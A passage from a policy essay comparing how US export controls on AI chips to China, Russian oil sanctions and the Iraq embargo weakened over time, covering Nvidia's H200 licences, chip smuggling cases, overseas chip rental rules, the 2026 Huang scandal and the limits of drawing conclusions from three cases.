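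In a CSIS article, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell agrees that the controls have pushed China to speed up work on its own chips. He also rejects the reasoning behind the GAIN AI Act. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips use different manufacturing processes, memory and packaging, so he thinks Nvidia couldn't practically switch production for China to production for Americans.

Supporters of the controls cite testimony that they have slowed China's progress in AI chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). This position also suits Anthropic's business, since it buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers.

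The H200 episode weakens Nvidia's argument. The United States allowed the sales, but the Chinese government kept the chips out, so Huawei had its protected market anyway. Nvidia could reply that Beijing became protective only because earlier controls had shown how risky it was to depend on American chips. That is plausible, and it counts against the decisions of 2022, but it doesn't show that selling more chips now would change Beijing's mind.

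### Why the H200 licences led to few sales

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to testimony from David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The US government was willing to approve sales, and by 11 May it had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Exports were still minimal in July, and in August Nvidia said its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero.

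China's government was the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. CSIS reports that in January Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders. The government later let a handful of companies import some, but used informal guidance to limit the number and steer buyers towards Chinese chips. The 25% charge also made the H200 less attractive. As both governments changed their minds, Nvidia had to stop and restart production and shipments, and it gave priority to newer chips for American customers.

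Loosening chip controls therefore increases trade only if the target government wants its companies to buy. Under the licences, Beijing could have admitted hundreds of thousands of chips whenever its own manufacturers fell short. That option became less valuable when Nvidia halted H200 shipments to China later in 2026.

Some H200s apparently reached buyers that licences were not supposed to cover. Reuters reported that a US-blacklisted Chinese university with close links to the army bought some in October 2026.

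### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because researchers rely on court cases, advertisements and interviews with sellers, and nobody knows what fraction of the trade these reveal.

The Financial Times found in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. If a server with eight chips sold for about $500,000, $1 billion would have bought 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year at the same rate. That annual figure is less than half the think tank's median but well within its range, and the true number could be higher because the $1 billion is a minimum.

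The licences of early 2026 covered about six times as many chips as the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. But the smuggled chips reached China, while the licensed ones had not shipped by May. According to Premise 4, relief for a few large firms will do more damage than scattered evasion, but with chips, evasion has done more damage so far.

Chip smuggling may be fairly concentrated. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Others in the scheme had put false labels on the chips.

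In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say it sent at least $510 million of them on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also say the accused set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. The government did not charge Super Micro itself.

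If the charges are correct, one intermediary handled more than ten times as much as the Texas network. This fits Stigler's point that a few secret deals with large customers are harder to detect than many small ones. Finding such an intermediary could stop a lot of smuggling at once, though its owners might set up another company in days.

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

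### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told the Senate that he doesn't believe it diverted chips.

Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues. Teter testified that Kessler had allowed him to speak to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

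Commerce then delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, although the Treasury had for several months wanted the company listed, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, which cites the Financial Times. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026.

A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and there could be an innocent explanation. It is normal to pass a serious case to the Justice Department, which handles criminal prosecutions, and investigators sometimes don't want a suspect blacklisted because that would alert it. But the Treasury presumably knew about these concerns and still wanted to act. If Commerce held back to protect Nvidia's business, this was the kind of non-enforcement that Bapat and Kwon's model predicts.

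Nvidia decided in 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, in the summer according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) and in October according to Reuters. Teter said he may not have told other Nvidia customers in Southeast Asia about the decision, so some of them may have continued to supply Megaspeed with equipment containing Nvidia's chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips was often easier than smuggling them, and it was usually legal. Before November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia could generally buy advanced chips without a US licence unless its parent company was Chinese. A Chinese developer could then rent those chips over the internet to train a model, without the hardware entering China. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers had reportedly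 done this (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Under the new rule, a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide chips to such data centres if it knows that the buyer will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. BIS uses the same score for single chips, and here it is added up across the data centre. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the total includes indirect access and combines data centres that have digital links. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, whereas developers usually train leading models on many thousands.

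A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work for many smaller jobs, but it would be awkward for training one large model because the chips need to exchange data quickly. The supplier also has to know what the data centre plans to do, so BIS will depend heavily on how carefully suppliers question their customers. BIS will review applications for larger deals case by case, so the rule doesn't prohibit them outright.

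The separate licence requirement for five countries is simpler because it applies to almost every advanced chip sent there, though it exempts some parties with US connections. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also introduces a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts preapproved entities.

The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The controls are now stricter than they were in practice in October 2026, but they cover fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule did.

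### The turn of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was an asset of China's intelligence services and was close to Jensen Huang. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and nobody has publicly proved the allegation. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her but said he never believed she worked for Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take him back.

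Commerce released its new rule on 16 November. The scandal may have hastened its release, but the department can hardly have written such a complicated rule in two weeks. According to The Standard, Nvidia had already warned in July that a proposal of this kind could have "a material impact" on its business. The rule took effect on 19 November, even though Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation and Huang was still out of the job. Trump intervened to restore Huang as chief executive but left the new restrictions in place.

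On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software to track chips' locations. It also suggested that, after years of resistance, it might support government limits on exports to US adversaries. Nvidia had little left to lose from limits on direct sales to China, but limits on Southeast Asian data centres could cost it more because Chinese demand had partly moved there.

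Members of Congress meanwhile pressed for four bills, each of which deals with a different weakness in the controls.

| Bill | What it would do | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips, as it can for arms sales | Relaxation by the president |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track their chips and report suspected diversion | Smuggling |
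| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China | Foreign toolmakers that the US doesn't fully control |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce regulate the rental of computing power | Overseas rental |

The latest version of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. This would end the case-by-case decisions on which Nvidia has lobbied so successfully.

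Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had put the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill by mid-July, before the scandal (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Beijing objected to a move that month to add three China-focused measures (Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)). The scandal made these proposals more popular, and their sponsors could use it as a public cause, much as Wilson expected political entrepreneurs to do. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was developing in favour of limits (The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). Democrats also won both chambers in the midterm elections, which gave Republicans a reason to settle the terms before January.

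### The hearing and the defence bill

At the hearing on 3 December, Republican and Democratic senators were about equally hostile to Huang. He told them that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to work with the government. He also said that, as far as he knew, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). But a person familiar with the matter told NPR that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas, some of them months earlier, as part of smuggling investigations in which it doesn't regard Nvidia as a target (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

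Congress had not settled the final defence bill by the day of the hearing. Supporters of the chip measures want to attach them to the bill because Trump needs the defence money and would find it hard to veto the whole bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable, but a Republican Senate aide warned that little time remained.

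Even if the measures pass, the administration will have to enforce them. Trump still defends Huang, and The Business Times reports that both parties consider the export-control agency short of experts. The Senate Banking Committee plans to question Lutnick about the agency's record on 17 December, and on 3 December it authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

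## How fast each regime weakened, and what else could explain it

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China 38 months after its chip controls began, and first waived its sanctions on Russian oil at sea 39 months after the price cap began. By these intervals, the two regimes weakened at almost the same speed. Other intervals give different answers, and the similarity may have a cause unrelated to either industry.

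| | Iraq | Russia | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 August 1990: UN embargo | 5 December 2022: price cap on crude | 7 October 2022: first BIS rules |
| First major relaxation | December 1996: Oil-for-Food begins | 5 March 2026: waiver for deliveries to India | 8 December 2025: H200 approval |
| Months between them | 76 | 39 | 38 |
| Best estimate of what got through | 25% of available oil exports in 2002 | 70% of crude exports in February 2026 | Perhaps a fifth of the forbidden computing power by the end of 2025 |
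| Later tightening | October 2001: new way of approving oil prices | June 2026: US waivers for oil at sea lapse | November 2026: limits on overseas rental |

### How much got through

The three estimates measure different things. The Iraqi figure is oil sold outside the UN's Programme. The Russian figure is crude shipped without mainstream Western insurance, and shipping much of it broke no rule, because the cap binds only companies in the participating countries.

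The chip figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

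To turn this into a share of forbidden trade, we have to guess what China would have bought without the controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch estimate that the leading designers' chips total about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Suppose China would have bought a fifth of that, or 4 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5% of the total, or about 1 million, excluding smuggled chips. The controls would then have caused a shortfall of about 3 million, of which smugglers filled 22%. Across Epoch's range for smuggling, that share runs from 10% to 53%, without allowing for error in the guess about demand.

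Smuggling may also have grown. The median estimate in CNAS (2025) is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024. The two studies use different methods, so the difference between 10% and a third isn't a reliable measure of growth. Trade records also suggest that smuggling continued. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were probably still reaching Chinese universities in the second half of 2025.

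### Which clock to use

A government can relax a restriction long before any trade follows. The Security Council first offered Iraq limited oil sales in August 1991, but Iraq refused the terms for almost five years. China also kept out most of the approved H200s, and exports were still minimal in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

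Sales eventually picked up. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to Chinese customers, about 2% of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia can't have counted all of those in the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion divided among 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. In November, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping.

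| Interval | Iraq | Russia | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first rules to the first broad offer of relief | 12 months | 39 months | 38 months |
| From the first rules to substantial trade under that relief | 76 months | 39 months | 46–48 months |
| From a major new restriction to relief from it | – | 4 months (Rosneft and Lukoil) | 3 months (H20) |

The Iraq embargo weakened fastest in the first row and slowest in the second. The chip controls and the Russian oil sanctions weakened at almost the same speed in the first row, but the oil sanctions weakened much faster in the second because the waiver covered tankers that were already at sea.

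Counting from the first rules is a fair way to measure how long governments kept a general policy, but a less fair way to measure how quickly the losers obtained relief. Nvidia could sell modified chips to China until April 2025, and its Chinese revenue grew until then, so it had little reason to campaign at full strength. Counting from April 2025, it got relief for the H20 in three months and for the H200 in eight. Russia's customers also benefited from the price cap, which gave them cheap oil. They had much more reason to complain after the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, and a waiver followed in a little over four months.

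These short intervals have a selection problem. People remember the H20 ban because the government reversed it, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines date from October 2022 and remain in force. An average that left out those restrictions would make the chip controls look much more fragile than they are.

The size and length of the relief also matter. The general waivers for Russian oil at sea lasted about three months in total, while the H200 rule was still in force in December 2026. But the H200 rule opened only part of the market. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked companies, according to the Associated Press, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them by May. Even those approvals seem to have required some internal pressure. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales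 faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

### One president relaxed both

The chip controls and the price cap began 59 days apart, and their first major relaxations came 87 days apart. The Biden administration had tightened both regimes until its last weeks, and both relaxations came between the tenth and fourteenth months of Donald Trump's second term. The similar times from start to first major relaxation, 38 and 39 months, may therefore reflect the change of president more than anything about oil traders or chip companies.

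Trump could act quickly because the rules let him and his officials do so. BIS can change its licensing policy by issuing a rule, and the Treasury can issue a general licence in a day. Trump used a waiver power to set aside nearly all the Graham Act's substantive measures, as Raufoglu reports in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called this a 60-day review, which would end in mid-December 2026, but the order sets no expiry date, according to Financial Express' *Inside Trump's Russia sanctions relief plan*.

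The European Union faced the same rise in oil prices and didn't copy the American waivers, which suggests that who held the waiver power mattered a good deal. But the same president also banned the H20, sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, and limited overseas chip rentals, so his preferences alone don't predict what he will do. Something else made relief attractive at particular moments, and it could have differed between the regimes.

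### Fuel prices are visible and chip prices are not

The obvious alternative explanation for the weakening of oil sanctions is the price of fuel. American diesel cost $6.31 a gallon in mid-October 2026, up from $3.65 a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027*). The political scientist Laurel Harbridge-Yong pointed out in a podcast cited by NOTUS, an American news site, that drivers pass large price signs every day and fill up often enough to notice a change. The public doesn't follow the price of an H200 AI chip in the same way.

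Researchers disagree about how much petrol prices affect a president's popularity. *Gasoline Prices and Presidential Approval Ratings of the United States* (Gupta, Pierdzioch and Tiwari, 2025) used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can detect uneven relationships without assuming their shape. Petrol prices were among the strongest predictors of approval in that study, according to *Researchers use machine learning to reveal how gasoline prices drive presidential approval* (Petrova, 2026). *Graphs about gas prices and presidential approval* (Morris, 2026) compared monthly changes under four presidents and found that a 10% rise in petrol prices went with a fall of only about one point in net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove).

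The two results are compatible because a variable can be one of the best predictors available and still have a small effect, and because a price that stays high for a year may hurt approval more than a single month of high prices. At Morris's rate, the 40% rise in petrol prices that NOTUS reports after the start of the Iran war would lower a president's approval by about four points. That could matter in a close election, but it is a small part of most presidents' unpopularity.

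The relationship between petrol prices and presidential approval has also become noisier over the past decade, according to New York Times charts described in FlowingData's *Approval ratings vs high gas prices* (2026). One reason is polarisation, which leaves fewer voters willing to change their minds about a president. Cheap fuel doesn't seem to help much. Kondik observes in *Low Gas Prices Don't Seem to be Moving the Needle for Trump* that petrol fell below $3 a gallon during the first year of Trump's second term while his ratings got worse. Still, a president may act on what he believes about fuel prices, regardless of the regression results.

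The timing of the waivers only partly fits the fuel-price explanation. Brent crude reached nearly $120 a barrel in March 2026, the month of the first waiver, but fell below $90 on 17 April, the day the Treasury renewed it, according to Kyiv Independent's *US renews Russian oil sanctions waiver for 1 month* (2026). Pump prices take time to follow crude down, so officials may still have been worried about voters. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extends Russian Oil Waiver for a Second Time* (2026) reports that by May several Asian governments facing fuel shortages were lobbying for another extension. Governments are much better organised than drivers, and their requests may explain the later renewals better than American public opinion does.

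Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the waivers earned Russia very little because its oil would have gone to China anyway, according to Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*. He was defending his own decision, but higher prices probably do explain most of the rise in Russia's monthly crude revenue, from about $6 billion in February to $11.3 billion in March (Berliner Zeitung, *102 Milliarden Dollar*, 2026).

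Fuel prices can't explain why the United States approved the H200, but they may explain why oil sanctions weakened as early as they did. In February 2026, before the war, Washington had already relaxed the chip controls and was increasing its pressure on Russian oil. Without the war, the chip controls might have kept weakening clearly faster than the oil sanctions, as the argument about concentrated interests predicts. This supports the argument, but it depends on what would have happened without the war.

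### Other suppliers

Many countries produce oil, while very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

This difference should make the chip controls easier to keep. China can't easily replace what it loses, and Nvidia is less likely to lose its customers for good. That matters in Bapat and Kwon's model because a sender worries about the market its firm gives up. A refiner that loses Russian crude can normally buy from another supplier, so an oil embargo harms the target's customers less but also gives the target more ways to sell. If the chip controls weakened as fast as oil sanctions despite this advantage, strong lobbying could be the reason.

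But oil's advantage disappears when supplies are short. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, India couldn't simply switch from Russian oil to Gulf oil. Rubio said that countries like India could not replace Russian supplies overnight, according to National Herald's *Rubio cites India's energy needs, US ties to defend Russia sanctions waiver*. He was defending the Graham Act waiver, but the shortage was real. During a crisis, the oil and compute markets are more alike than the number of producers in each suggests.

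### Burned oil and lasting chips

A smuggled chip keeps working for years, unlike a smuggled barrel of oil, which is soon used up. Suppose smugglers bring in 100,000 chips a year for three years, the government then stops all smuggling, and each chip lasts five years.

| Year | Chips smuggled | Smuggled chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
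| 4 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The chips provide 1.5 million chip-years of computing, 60% of it after the smuggling has ended. If the smuggled goods were oil that the buyer used within a year, perfect enforcement from year 4 would end the benefit almost at once. A short lapse in chip controls therefore does more lasting damage than the same lapse in an oil embargo, and tightening the rules afterwards undoes less of the damage.

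Two facts limit this argument. Chips become outdated quickly, so a five-year-old chip is worth much less to a developer than a new one. Oil sanctions on Russia are meant to cut its income rather than its customers' supplies. Russia can save the money or spend it on weapons that last for years, so a month of high earnings may have lasting effects too.

A good's durability affects how much harm a lapse in enforcement does, but it doesn't explain why a government would allow the lapse. If anything, officials who understood that effect should have been more careful with chips. Durability does matter when comparing how fast the two regimes weakened, because the same rate of weakening can cause much more harm in one than in the other.

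### What the large datasets show

Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, summarise the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Among sanctions that have ended, those imposed in the 1950s lasted an average of more than 13 years, and those imposed in the 2010s lasted an average of 2.7 years. Part of this drop arises because long-lived sanctions from the 2010s are still running and so aren't included in the average.

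The price cap and the chip controls both lasted more than 32 months before their first major relaxation, and neither has ended. They don't look unusually short-lived by this standard, though the database records when a sanction ends, not when it gradually weakens.

Felbermayr and colleagues also report research finding that a sender is more likely to give up sanctions without getting what it wanted if it uses trade sanctions rather than financial ones, and if the countries involved are more democratic and open to trade. The United States and its allies fit those conditions fairly well in both of the current cases. Both regimes are therefore likely to be relaxed eventually, but the conditions don't show which should be relaxed first.

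Sanctions by large coalitions hurt the target more. Joint sanctions reduce trade more than sanctions by one country do, although the effects vary widely, even among EU members. Joint sanctions may also succeed more often. In a sample of 1,325 cases from the TIES data, 56% of them succeeded, compared with 35% of sanctions imposed by one country. Earlier research on smaller samples found no such advantage, possibly because governments join forces mainly over the hardest disputes.

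Using the same 1,325 cases, researchers scored each leading sender's commitment in up to five of its previous sanctions and found that senders with a record of keeping their sanctions were more likely to lead a joint effort. Long membership of international organisations made little difference to those senders, but it helped those with a poor record. The results concern how coalitions begin, not how long they last. Still, they suggest that a country that keeps relaxing its own rules may struggle to recruit partners next time, which officials may overlook when they grant a waiver.

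A simple model of competition shows why partners hesitate. Suppose several identical sellers choose how much to supply to the target, and one of them then stops selling because of sanctions. If there were *n* sellers at first, each remaining seller's profit is multiplied by

((*n* + 1) / *n*)<sup>2</sup>.

When one of two sellers leaves a market, the other earns 2.25 times as much as before, but when one of ten leaves, each remaining seller earns only 21% more. So when there are few suppliers, they can weaken a regime even if none of them lobbies, because each gains so much when another leaves. This applies better to chipmaking tools, where Dutch and Japanese companies can take American business, than to AI chips, where Huawei can't expand fast enough to replace Nvidia.

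None of these datasets can settle whether concentrated interests weaken sanctions faster. The Global Sanctions Database has no information on particular products or industries, so it doesn't show whether a ban hurts four firms or 10,000.

### What three regimes cannot show

Iraq, Russia and the chip controls provide only one first relaxation each, which is very little evidence about underlying rates. If the chip controls had the same chance of a major relaxation every month, a first relaxation after 38 months would be consistent, at the 95% level, with an average wait anywhere between about 10 months and 125 years.

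Comparing two regimes is no easier. A researcher would need about 33 relaxations of each kind of restriction to have an 80% chance of detecting that one kind relaxes twice as fast as the other. Even then, the comparison would be misleading if all the cases with concentrated interests happened under one president, or all the cases with diffuse interests happened during an oil shock. Iraq also complicates the comparison because concern about hunger drove the main relaxation there.

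Comparing more similar controls would be more informative because it would hold some of these factors constant. The controls on chips and on chipmaking tools have the same target, are run by the same American agency and began on the same date. Nvidia had most of the Chinese market for AI chips, while several toolmakers in three countries share the Chinese market for tools. If concentration matters most, the tool controls should have weakened more slowly, and so far they have. But the toolmakers could still sell China many older machines, so they also had less reason to object.

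Extreme ultraviolet machines are a harder test for the theory. ASML is their only maker, so its interest is as concentrated as an interest can be, yet it has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government licensed a sale in 2018 but, after American pressure, didn't renew the licence the next year. ASML had plenty of other buyers for the machines. A study of many products could check whether a dominant firm obtains relief mainly when it has unsold stock, as Nvidia did after the H20 ban.

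On the oil side, crude oil and liquefied natural gas allow a similar comparison, because the target and the war are the same. Gas needs specialised tankers and terminals, so fewer companies trade it. If concentration works as the theory says, restrictions on gas should produce more exemptions for particular parties and less smuggling than restrictions on oil. The exemption for Dynagas fits this prediction. So does a clause in the Graham Act, described by Cassidy Levy Kent, that spares some countries from the tariffs if they took less than 15% of Russia's gas exports and have significantly cut their purchases. The act has no such clause for small buyers of oil, but it threatens only the five largest importers anyway. Gas is also harder to replace than oil, which could explain the leniency even without lobbying. One could separate these explanations by comparing gas importers that depend equally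 on Russia but differ in how many companies handle the trade.
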